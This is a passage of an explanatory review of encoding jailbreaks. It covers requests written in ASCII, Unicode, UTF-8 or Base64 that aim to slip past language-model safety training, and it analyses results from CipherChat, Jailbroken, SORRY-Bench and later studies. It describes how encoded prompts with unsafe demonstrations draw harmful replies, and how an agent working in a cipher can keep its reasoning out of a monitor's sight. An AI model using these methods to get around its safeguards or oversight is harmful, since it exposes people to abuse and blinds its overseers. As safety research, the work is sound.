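# Jailbreaks written in ASCII, Unicode and UTF-8 character codes

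## How character codes work and why safety training might miss them

An encoding jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse, by writing the request in a code the model can read. The codes covered here are the numbers computers use for letters. Three public standards (ASCII, Unicode and UTF-8) assign or store these numbers, so anyone can look up which number stands for which letter. Interest in using them to get around a model's safeguards dates largely from 2023, when Yuan and colleagues published CipherChat, which tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 would answer harmful questions written in such codes.

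According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pretrain a chat model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. In post-training they refine the model, partly by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak tries to get around it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The attacker in the paper can only type into a chat window and cannot alter the model's internals or its standing instructions. In an encoding jailbreak, P′ contains P written in another notation.

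### Letters as numbers

ASCII has 128 character codes: 95 for printable characters (unaccented English letters, digits, punctuation and the space) and 33 for control characters such as the line break. In ASCII, "Hello" is 72 101 108 108 111. Programmers often write the same numbers in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. "Hello" is then 48 65 6C 6C 6F, where 48 means four sixteens plus eight, or 72.

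Unicode does the same job for the world's other scripts. Its numbers are called code points and are written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Chinese character 你, "you", has the code point U+4F60, or 20320 in decimal, according to Codepoints' *U+4F60 CJK Unified Ideograph-4F60*. One byte has eight bits and can only hold numbers up to 255, so UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each code point. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies that code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three bytes with the pattern 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the bits of the code point replace the x's. In binary, 4F60 is 0100 111101 100000 when split to fit this pattern. Filling the pattern gives 11100100 10111101 10100000, or E4 BD A0 in hexadecimal.

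The three standards agree for English letters. Unicode kept ASCII's 128 numbers unchanged, and UTF-8 stores each of them as a single byte of the same value. "H" is 72 in ASCII, which is 48 in hexadecimal, so it is U+0048 in Unicode and the byte 48 in UTF-8. An English request spelled out in "ASCII", "Unicode" or "UTF-8" therefore consists of the same numbers. If a model handles the three differently, the cause must be how someone wrote the numbers, or chance. The standards differ for Chinese characters such as 你, which have no ASCII code.

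### What the model receives

A language model processes text in tokens, not letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of four characters of English per token. simonw's *ttok*, a counting tool built on OpenAI's tokenizer, counts "Hello world" as two tokens, one for each word.

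"Hello" is a single token, but it takes at least five when written in decimal character codes. *Tokenization counts* (2024) notes that the tokenizer behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so each character code is one token. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), so "Hello" takes fourteen tokens, not counting spaces. A question of 100 characters is about 25 tokens in English but at least 100 in decimal codes on GPT-4's tokenizer. The token "101" doesn't itself indicate the letter "e". The model must have learned that link in training, and it must then apply it letter by letter and assemble the letters into words.

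Computers store nearly all text as UTF-8, and most current tokenizers work directly on the stored bytes, as Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) explain in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. When a user types 你, the tokenizer receives the bytes E4 BD A0 and produces the ordinary tokens of Chinese text. An encoding jailbreak differs from this ordinary use of UTF-8 because it spells the bytes out as visible letters and digits. The tokenizer then receives an "E", a "4", a space and so on, each of which has its own character code (the digit "4" is number 52), and the model has to decode the sequence to recover the original text.

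### Techniques that look similar

Several other tricks have similar names, and results for one do not necessarily apply to another. The closest to character codes is Base64, a scheme for sending arbitrary data through channels that accept only text. It takes three bytes at a time, regroups their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes a printable character for each group, so "Hel" becomes "SGVs". (Wei and colleagues mistakenly describe it as three characters per byte, but this does not affect their experiments.) Base64 characters therefore do not correspond to individual letters, as the numbers in a character code do for English text.

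A Caesar cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of three turns "Hello" into "Khoor", and a shift of thirteen, known as ROT13, turns it into "Uryyb". The shift is the key, which the reader needs to know or guess. Researchers often call character codes ciphers too, though these codes have no key.

ASCII art has little in common with ASCII codes except the name. *ArtPerception* (2025) and *ASCII Attack* (2026) describe jailbreaks that use pictures drawn with typed characters. The model has to recognize the shapes in these pictures, and arithmetic doesn't help it do that.

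Unlike a message written out in character codes, a sentence containing look-alike or invisible characters looks normal to a person, even though the numbers underneath have changed. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) and the Latin "a" (U+0061) are practically identical on a screen, and zero-width characters take up no visible space. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests such substitutions as a separate encoding from Base64, with quite different results.

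### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work. One, competing objectives, concerns requests that the model's safety training covers. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its reply by eagerly agreeing. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening. GPT-4 gave the restricted answer to 22% of the harmful prompts under this attack, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with "Hello!" instead.

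Mismatched generalization, the hypothesis that matters for character codes, concerns requests that safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and far more varied text, so a model learns to handle kinds of requests that it was never taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models pick up Base64 during pretraining and learn to follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably includes no inputs that unnatural. The model then follows the instructions instead of refusing. ASCII tables and hexadecimal listings are common on the web and in program code, so the same reasoning should apply to character codes, though this is only an analogy until someone tests it.

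If the hypothesis is right, a model that cannot read a code should be immune to jailbreaks written in it, simply because it cannot understand the requests. A model that can read the code should refuse less often than it does in plain English, even when the prompt contains no pressure to comply. Competing objectives alone would not predict this drop in refusals.

Researchers still use the scheme. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two types and uses Base64 as its example of a mismatch. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined techniques, hypothesizing that those a model resists individually may together put a request outside what its safety training covers.

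### The Base64 test of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the idea in April and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took half of their 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and adapted the other half from a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models. The prompts were a demanding test because the developers already knew about them and had used them to inform safety training. Wei and colleagues labelled every response by hand as a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear, which meant that the model did not understand the request or strayed from it.

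The table gives the share of the 32 prompts that each model answered, with the share of unclear outcomes in parentheses. The rest were refusals.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% (3%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (0%) |
| Base64 request, Base64 answer | 34% (0%) | 38% (6%) | 3% (91%) |
| Base64 request, ordinary answer | 9% (3%) | 0% (3%) | 0% (47%) |
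| Plain request, Base64 answer | 6% (0%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (91%) |
| Base64 request, no instructions | 16% (3%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (100%) |

The results support the first prediction well. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not well defended, since one popular role-play jailbreak got answers from it on 97% of the same prompts. Base64 got answers on 3%, and nearly all the other responses were unclear. Each model also received one harmless riddle, whose answer is "unicorn", in every form. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed it in all four Base64 versions and GPT-4 solved it in all four, so the weaker model escaped this attack because it could not read the prompts.

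The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. When only the request was encoded, which is the purest test of whether an unfamiliar notation gets past safety training, GPT-4 answered 9% of the prompts and Claude answered none. Most of the effect appeared only when the answer had to be in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, an influence that the eager-opening attack also exploits. This fits one of their transcripts, in which GPT-4 received a Base64 request, was free to reply in English, and wrote out the decoded request before refusing it. If the answer must also be encoded, the model need never restate the request in plain English. The full attack is therefore not a clean case of mismatched generalization, and some of its strength may come from the other failure.

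*Recoverable but Unused* (November 2026) tested this step more directly. It used harmful requests rewritten in another script, 50 for each pair of scripts, and had the model decode each request in one turn and answer it in the next. Refusal returned where the decoding was accurate. For ITRANS, a way of typing Indian scripts in Latin letters, the decoded text closely matched the original, with similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.92. For Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits, the scores were only 0.45 to 0.80. With Arabizi, models sometimes decoded a harmful keyword as an innocent phrase and answered that instead, so specific harmful content stayed at 0% to 2%. The paper tested scripts rather than number codes, but its result is good evidence that a model can have the information it needs to refuse and still fail to use it until the plain text is written out.

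The experiment used only 32 prompts, too few to rank GPT-4 against Claude, since GPT-4's 34% is 11 prompts and Claude's 38% is 12. A standard 95% interval around 11 out of 32 runs from about 20% to 52%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Wei and colleagues chose the prompts to cover many kinds of harm. The rise from 1 prompt to 11 when GPT-4 received the full attack is too large to attribute to chance. The rise from 1 to 3 when only the request was in Base64 could easily be chance, and so could the gap between those 3 and the 5 that GPT-4 answered with no instructions at all. Wei and colleagues also ran a second set of 317 prompts, but only for their three strongest attacks. Two of those combined Base64 with several other tricks, and none used Base64 alone. They also did not consider whether harmful answers were accurate or useful when labeling them.

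The single riddle is also a weak control. Claude failed it under the full attack, the condition in which it gave most of its harmful answers, so one riddle is little evidence of what a model can read. It is even weaker evidence of why a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may refuse most encoded harmful prompts because it recognizes the harm or because it rejects everything in that format, and that only testing harmless requests in the same encoding can distinguish the two.

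The authors were cautious about this explanation because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, and without their training data the evidence could only be indirect. They were more confident that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because safety training has to cover every new code a model learns to read. They argued that any filter placed around the model has to read those codes too. GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13 in 2023, with 62% of outcomes unclear, and they expected that a successor might. The strongest models can now read much more than letter codes. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly changed small compiled programs in 491 of 500 runs when given only their bits, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 238. Among smaller models, none of the four with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 could read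 Base64.

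## The CipherChat experiments on ChatGPT and GPT-4

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested character codes directly, with 2,189 queries in both English and Chinese. The Base64 test had 32 prompts and no character codes. They ran CipherChat on two OpenAI models from June 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 (which they call both ChatGPT and Turbo) and the stronger GPT-4-0613. Both models often gave unsafe replies in code, and GPT-4 usually did so more often than Turbo. They concluded that "the more powerful the model, the unsafer the response with ciphers".

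### How the test worked

The queries came from a Chinese benchmark introduced in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023). Sun, Zhang and colleagues built it by asking crowdworkers for prompts likely to draw unsafe replies and paying double for prompts that succeeded. Yuan and colleagues used 11 of the benchmark's 14 categories, including crimes, insults, privacy and mental health, and took 199 queries from each. They left out queries tied to Chinese culture and made the English versions with Google Translate and manual correction.

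CipherChat places a long prompt before each encoded query. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert in the code, tells it to converse in that code, and explains how the code works. It then presents three unsafe demonstrations, also in code. Human annotators wrote the harmful answers, and all 199 queries in a domain share the same three demonstrations. The prompt also tells the model not to translate, because in early trials models tended to turn the encoded query into plain language. That instruction may matter a good deal, since *Recoverable but Unused* found that refusals returned once a model had accurately written out the plain text.

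A simple program decoded the replies, and GPT-4 then judged each one safe or unsafe, using a question written for the domain. The unsafety rate is the share of all replies, including nonsensical ones, that GPT-4 judged unsafe. To find out whether the models could use a code at all, two annotators read 50 replies per code in the Crimes domain and marked each as valid if it was natural and relevant to the query. Refusals counted as valid, which is how both models scored 100% for validity and 0% for unsafety in plain language.

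### ASCII for English, Unicode for Chinese

ASCII queries consisted of decimal numbers separated by spaces. ASCII, Unicode and UTF-8 give English letters the same codes, so testing Unicode or UTF-8 separately in English would have added little. In the first version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues describe the character encodings as mainly for Chinese.

The CipherChat paper defines "Unicode" as a unique number for every character, and "UTF" only as a universal standard with a wide range of characters. "Unicode" probably meant written-out code points, and "UTF" written-out UTF-8 bytes. The definitions don't specify the notation, which affects the tokens a model receives, so differences between the Unicode and UTF results may have little to do with the standards.

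The paper also wrongly describes ASCII as covering most characters of other languages. Chinese characters have no ASCII codes, so the Chinese queries labelled "ASCII" must have used some other numbering. Only 6% of each model's replies to these queries were valid.

### What counted as unsafe

Averaged over the 11 domains, Turbo gave unsafe replies to English queries in ASCII 23.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time. For Chinese queries in Unicode, the rates were 17.4% for Turbo and 45.2% for GPT-4.

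These averages don't measure how often the models helped with harmful requests, because many of the queries request nothing harmful. The sample query for the Physical Harm domain asks whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight. The one for Mental Health comes from a person who has lost all hope, and the one for Insult is a complaint about a program without a search function. A model has no reason to refuse any of these, so the exchange is unsafe only if the model replies badly. In the paper's examples, GPT-4 answers the eyesight question with sarcasm and agrees that programmers are useless. Translation made some queries even milder. One Chinese query asks how to toy with (玩弄) one's colleagues, which became "play with my colleagues" in English.

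Nearly all of GPT-4's replies were unsafe in Unfairness, Insult and Mental Health, where the sample queries are remarks or pleas that call for a decent reply. The rate was lower in Privacy and in two of the domains that Sun and colleagues designed as attacks. Much of the 72.1% may therefore come from GPT-4 copying the hostile tone of the three demonstrations. The CipherChat prompt did cause the hostility, since Sun and colleagues found only about 1.6% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies unsafe on the benchmark's public test prompts.

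The judge decided whether a reply was harmful, but nobody checked whether it would help a criminal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) identifies low-quality replies as the main source of inflated success rates in earlier jailbreak tests. Most of the jailbreaks tested there also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The criticism about low-quality replies fits CipherChat's published example on counterfeit money, in which GPT-4 complies but gives generic advice such as finding a reliable source. The CipherChat team released its query-reply pairs, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CipherChat*, a copy of the project's description, so others can regrade them by a stricter standard.

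### Reading the code and answering in it

The Crimes domain is the closest to an ordinary jailbreak test, though it too contains some innocent remarks. It is also the only domain with validity rates. The table gives both rates for Crimes, with a dash for any code in which the model hardly ever produced a valid reply.

| Form of the query | Turbo valid | Turbo unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
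|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English, unsafe demonstrations | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| ASCII, English | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher, English | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| "UTF", Chinese | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| "Unicode", Chinese | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |

In ASCII, GPT-4's unsafety rate is nearly double Turbo's, but Turbo produced a valid reply less than half the time. Dividing unsafety by validity gives about 78% for Turbo (37.2 out of 48) and 68% for GPT-4. The same division gives 75% for Turbo and 47% for GPT-4 in "UTF", and 37% and 11% in "Unicode". Turbo's lower ASCII score in this domain may come only from failing to read the queries, since it seems to have been no safer than GPT-4 when it could read them.

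Dividing the unsafety rates by the validity rates gives only rough estimates, because the validity rates come from 50 replies and the unsafety rates from all 199. Turbo had 24 valid replies out of 50, and the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 35% to 61%, which would put its ratio between about 60% and 100%. This uncertainty is reason to doubt that GPT-4 was less safe here, but it doesn't show that Turbo was less safe.

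The judge was also least accurate on these replies. It agreed with human annotators on 98% of GPT-4's ASCII replies but on only 79.2% of Turbo's. That figure corresponds to 19 out of 24, and the accuracy figures for the other codes match their numbers of valid replies equally well. The annotators therefore seem to have checked the judge only on valid replies, leaving out half of Turbo's ASCII replies. Some invalid replies repeated the query or one of the harmful demonstrations, and a judge could easily label such a copy unsafe. The first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper describes a filter that removed Turbo's replies in these codes if they overlapped too much with the query, but it would not have caught copies of the demonstrations.

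A separate test on harmless tasks gives better evidence that Turbo had trouble reading the code. The researchers gave both models 100 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection, with the same prompt and demonstrations. GPT-4 carried out 98% of the instructions successfully in ASCII, and Turbo 37%. Codes that could not have appeared in either model's pretraining data, such as a randomly scrambled alphabet, did not work even with more than ten demonstrations. These results support the prediction that a code will not jailbreak a model that cannot read it.

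The ability to read the code explains less of the gap in the other domains. If 48% of Turbo's ASCII replies were valid there too, its average of 23.7% would mean that about half of its valid replies were unsafe, still well below GPT-4's 72%. This is a guess, because nobody measured validity outside Crimes, but it is consistent with the paper's explanation that GPT-4 is better at following the prompt as well as at reading the code. In domains full of innocent queries, following the prompt largely means imitating the demonstrations.

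### How much the code contributes

The prompt combines a code with three examples of bad behavior, and either could cause the unsafe replies. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to find out which did. The table shows the results for GPT-4 on the English Crimes queries.

| Query | Demonstrations | Role prompt | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | None | No | 0% |
| Plain English | Unsafe | No | 1.0% |
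| ASCII | None | Yes | 6.5% |
| ASCII | Safe | Yes | 2.0% |
| ASCII | Unsafe | No | 57.8% |
| ASCII | Unsafe | Yes | 68.3% |

Unsafe demonstrations without a code drew unsafe replies to 2 of the 199 queries (1%), and ASCII without demonstrations drew them to 13 (6.5%). If the two worked independently, using both should draw unsafe replies to about 7% of queries. The actual rate was 68.3%, so nearly all of the effect comes from the combination.

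ASCII alone was a weak jailbreak. The 6.5% rate could partly reflect trouble with the code, since the model had no examples to learn from. Safe demonstrations (harmless questions with harmless answers, all in ASCII) remove most of that problem, and the rate fell to 2.0%, or 4 queries, when they were included. Three harmless examples probably also encourage a harmless reply. Even so, if safety training didn't carry over to ASCII, GPT-4 should have answered far more of these queries harmfully.

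The code itself also made GPT-4 more likely to give unsafe replies. In the cleanest comparison, which leaves out the role prompt, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the queries when the query and demonstrations were in plain English, and to 57.8% when they were in ASCII. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the explanation of the code was removed along with the role.) GPT-4 almost always ignored the unsafe demonstrations in plain English but usually followed them in ASCII. This fits mismatched generalization, though it was mainly GPT-4's resistance to pressure from the prompt that failed to carry over to ASCII. However, the replies were in ASCII too, and Wei and colleagues found that Base64 had most of its effect when the answer also had to be encoded. CipherChat did not test encoded queries with plain replies, so its results can't separate the effect of encoding the query from that of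 encoding the reply.

In Chinese, by contrast, GPT-4's unsafety rate without the role prompt was 2.5% in "UTF" and 0.0% in "Unicode", compared with 0.5% for the same demonstrations in plain Chinese. The codes had little effect on the rate unless the prompt also told GPT-4 to converse in them.

The number of demonstrations also mattered. In the first version of the paper, a single unsafe demonstration raised GPT-4's rate in ASCII from 6.5% to 57.8%, and five raised it to 78.9%. Turbo's rate fell from 43.7% with one demonstration to 28.1% with five. The authors attribute this to the models' different capabilities. The gap between the two models in ASCII was therefore 14 points with one demonstration and 51 with five.

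### SelfCipher, a code that encodes nothing

The SelfCipher prompt contains no code. The query, demonstrations and reply are all in ordinary language, but the role prompt describes the conversation as taking place in a "Cipher Code". GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English Crimes queries, slightly more than in ASCII, and to 53.3% of the Chinese ones.

SelfCipher needs both its role prompt and its demonstrations. In English, the rate dropped to 3.0% without the demonstrations and to 1.0% without the role prompt. Replacing only the words "Cipher Code" with "English" also lowered it to 1.0%. In Chinese, replacing them with "Chinese" lowered the rate to 9.6%.

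Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have a "secret cipher", which the prompt brings out. In the first version of their paper, they reported that GPT-4 produced sentences in ROT13 when asked for sample translations into its language, but the rule changed between attempts. They added that they could not claim causality, and the version published at the 2024 ICLR conference replaces the ROT13 examples with a few strings of scrambled letters, digits and symbols. They also offer a simpler explanation, which seems more likely: safety training took place mostly in natural language, and telling a model that it is using something else makes that training less effective. In their example, replacing "Cipher" with a made-up word also worked, while replacing it with "human language" led to a refusal.

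The SelfCipher result makes it hard to attribute the 68.3% in ASCII to the code alone. Either a real code without the role prompt or the role prompt without a real code was enough to make GPT-4 follow the bad examples in English. SelfCipher uses ordinary English, which safety training certainly covered, so its result looks more like an effect of competing objectives than of an unfamiliar notation.

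### Testing "too smart to be safe"

The paper's title blames GPT-4's unsafe behavior on its intelligence, but the paper's own data contain several exceptions.

In the Crimes domain, 10.7% of GPT-4's replies in "Unicode" were unsafe, against 26.6% of Turbo's, although GPT-4 read the code better. This exception disappeared with five demonstrations instead of three, when the unsafe rates were 43.7% for GPT-4 and 29.7% for Turbo. GPT-4 also did worse on average across the 11 domains.

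The results with safe demonstrations are a more serious problem for the claim. Turbo's unsafety rate was 22.6% in ASCII, 43.7% in "UTF" and 13.6% in "Unicode", while GPT-4's was 2.0%, 1.5% and 1.0%. The stronger model was therefore safer in all three character codes when the prompt contained no examples of harmful behavior. Turbo's numbers are somewhat suspect, given how the judge performed on its replies, and its 43.7% in "UTF" is even higher than the 39.2% it reached with unsafe demonstrations. Even so, the gap between the two models is too wide and consistent to ignore.

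Anthropic's 2023 model, Claude 2, is the clearest counterexample. It gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII queries in the Crimes domain, and none was unsafe. The sample was apparently 50 replies, so the true unsafe rate could be as high as 7%, still far below GPT-4's 68.3%. SelfCipher got unsafe replies from Claude 2 only 6% of the time. A model could therefore read ASCII nearly as well as GPT-4 and stay safe under this attack. This suggests differences in training, although the paper has no evidence on what Anthropic did differently.

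The open Llama 2 models could not converse in ASCII, and neither could Falcon-Chat, a much larger open model with 180 billion parameters. With SelfCipher, 70% of Falcon-Chat's replies were unsafe, compared with 16% and 24% for the smaller Llama 2 models and none for the largest. The authors suspect that the largest Llama 2 did better because the website where they ran it had a built-in safety prompt.

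Of the eight models in the ICLR version, only GPT-4 and Claude 2 could read ASCII reliably, and they behaved in opposite ways. The claim about stronger models is based mostly on comparing GPT-4 with Turbo, which could read about half of what it received.

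## Later comparisons of decoding ability and refusal

Later studies tested many more models than CipherChat did. They agree that encoding jailbreaks fail on weaker models because those models can't read the codes, but they give much less support to the idea that stronger models comply. Counting harmful answers is not enough to settle that question, because a model that gives none may have understood the request and refused it, or may have failed to understand it.

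### ASCII in SORRY-Bench

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the same requests in plain English and in ASCII. They assembled 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrote each one in 20 ways, including ASCII and three other codes. For the codes, they used CipherChat's method and its prompt with example exchanges. They then decoded the replies, and a small language model trained on human ratings judged them. This judge counted a reply as compliance only if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request. That standard is stricter than CipherChat's, which could count a callous remark as unsafe.

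The table gives the share of requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Plain English | ASCII |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 2% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0% |

Mistral 7B was scored as refusing every request encoded in ASCII, but safety training is a poor explanation for this because the model complied with two thirds of the same requests in plain English. Xie and colleagues found that most of the models could not understand or carry out the encoded requests and often produced nonsense, which they scored as refusal.

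GPT-4o was the only model that complied more often with ASCII requests than with plain ones. Its compliance rate rose from 30% to 42%, a difference of about 53 requests out of 440, which is too many to be chance. This looks like the CipherChat pattern, but the ASCII requests came with CipherChat's long prompt and the plain ones did not. Since the code and the unsafe demonstrations in CipherChat had worked mainly in combination, the increase can't be attributed to ASCII alone.

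The 42% also includes requests that GPT-4o would have answered anyway. Many developers allow some of the 44 topics, such as legal advice and political campaigning. The remaining 58% consists of refusals and failed attempts. GPT-4o complied with 10% of the requests in Morse code and none in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, probably because it had trouble reading these two codes.

ASCII was a weak attack compared with ordinary persuasion. GPT-4o complied with 82% to 95% of the requests when they were rewritten in plain English with appeals to logic, evidence or authority, or with a misleading pretext.

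GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1% is far below the result in CipherChat, where an earlier version gave unsafe replies to 37% of the ASCII queries on crime. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests and the model versions differed. But the stricter judge didn't count nonsense as a success, and the drop adds to the doubts about how CipherChat scored Turbo's replies.

### The same requests on newer models

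In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues repeated the exercise in November 2026 with a slightly revised set of requests. They mainly studied whether models that reason at length before answering are less safe, but they also ran all 20 rewritings on nine models and on four sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning switched on and off. They averaged the ASCII result with those for the Caesar cipher, Atbash and Morse code. The table shows compliance rates for some of the models.

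| Model | Plain English | Persuasion | Four codes, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 58.6% | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0% | 97.1% | 6.9% |

Even if a model never complied in the other three codes, its ASCII rate could be at most four times its average, or about 3% for the two Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o's average over the same four codes in SORRY-Bench was roughly 25%. On this measure, the strong models of 2026 complied with harmful requests in these codes far less often than GPT-4o did in 2024, which is the opposite of what one would expect from CipherChat's title.

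Latif and colleagues warn that a low score on encoded requests may mean that the model failed to decode them. This is the most likely explanation for the small models. Qwen3-8B complied with 97% of the requests when they came with some persuasion, and it would be unlikely to refuse them only when they were in Morse code. The explanation is less plausible for Claude Opus 4.8 in ASCII, since Anthropic's own tests showed that an earlier Opus model could decode ASCII numbers.

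However, the scoring doesn't distinguish a refusal from a helpful answer in ordinary English. Latif and colleagues put every reply through the decoder, whether or not the model had written it in code, as SORRY-Bench also does. The decoder turns an ordinary English reply into noise, which the judge counts as non-compliance. The 0.8% therefore means only that the Claude models rarely gave harmful help in the code itself. This is probably mostly because they refused, but the test can't confirm that.

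A commercial model's score can also depend on more than the model itself. In another part of the audit, GPT-5.5 returned no text for 54 of the 440 plain requests, and its provider blocked another 37.

### How much ability survives the code

Harmless questions give a better measure of decoding, because a model has little reason to refuse them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They collected 28 jailbreaks, including 19 that use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from people who had tested Anthropic's safeguards for rewards or under official partnerships. They applied each jailbreak to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, chosen mainly to test biology. They tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

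For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated what share of its normal accuracy the model lost. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 normally got 64.6% right and averaged 39.1% under the jailbreaks, a loss of about 39%. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a loss of under 6%.

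Across all five sets, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Both averages include the nine jailbreaks that use no cipher. About two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from one set of long questions about DNA cloning, where its accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

Length is a likely reason for the difference. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a cloning question, compared with about 2,200 to a GPQA question. Zhu and colleagues found that losses rose with the number of added tokens, including among the ciphers alone, and character codes add many tokens. They found no clear effect from the strangeness of the text.

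One of the 19 ciphers encodes the question as decimal ASCII numbers and includes an instruction to decode them step by step. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from the GPQA questions and found that Opus 4.5 could decode this scheme but Haiku 4.5 could not. Across the three models whose transcripts they checked, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at answering (0.79). The Opus models often did best when told to write out the decoded question first, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked only for the answer. Attackers had invented some of the ciphers, and stronger models generally lost less accuracy on those as well, though a few remained hard for every model.

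Haiku 4.5's failure is surprising because GPT-4 had carried out nearly all of CipherChat's simple instructions in ASCII more than two years earlier, but the tasks were very different. A GPQA question can be long and full of technical terms, and a few wrongly decoded characters may make it unanswerable. CipherChat also gave GPT-4 three worked examples in ASCII. A model that can read a one-line request in ASCII may therefore still fail on a long chemistry question.

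The multiple-choice format also makes the weaker models look better at decoding than they are. A model that understands nothing will still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly on a four-option test. Half of the prompting strategies put the answer options in plain text in a second message, which could help a model that had decoded only part of the question.

These results measure how much ability a model retains under a jailbreak, not how often it fails to refuse. A model could answer every encoded biology question correctly and still refuse every harmful request in the same code. Zhu and colleagues calculated the losses regardless of whether a jailbreak gets past any safeguard, and most of the 28 do not defeat Anthropic's current filters. But their results do undermine reliance on the protection that Mistral 7B had in SORRY-Bench. A developer can't assume that a strong model will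 be unable to read an encoded request, or that it will answer poorly if it complies.

Longer tasks may be an exception for now. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The model worked as an agent that could search the web and delegate to copies of itself. With nine of the jailbreaks, its scores fell by 40% on average. By default, the agent decoded the instructions once and did the rest in plain English, which an outside monitor could read. The researchers therefore told it to use the cipher throughout, but with the ASCII scheme it did so in only 27.5% of its turns, the lowest share of the five ciphers they tried.

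### Refusals that ignore the request

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether refusals of encoded requests depend on the requests' content by encoding both harmful and harmless requests. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and matched 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. Their main measure, the harm gap, is the refusal rate on the harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. The harm gap is zero if a model refuses every request or none.

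Their main results used Unicode substitutions rather than numeric codes. In the principal one, they replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and told the model about the substitution in a line before the request. The model has to recognize unfamiliar versions of letters but doesn't have to turn numbers into letters, so the results apply to ASCII only by analogy.

| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Look-alikes: harmful refused | Look-alikes: harmless refused | Harm gap |
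|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0.82 → 0.00 |
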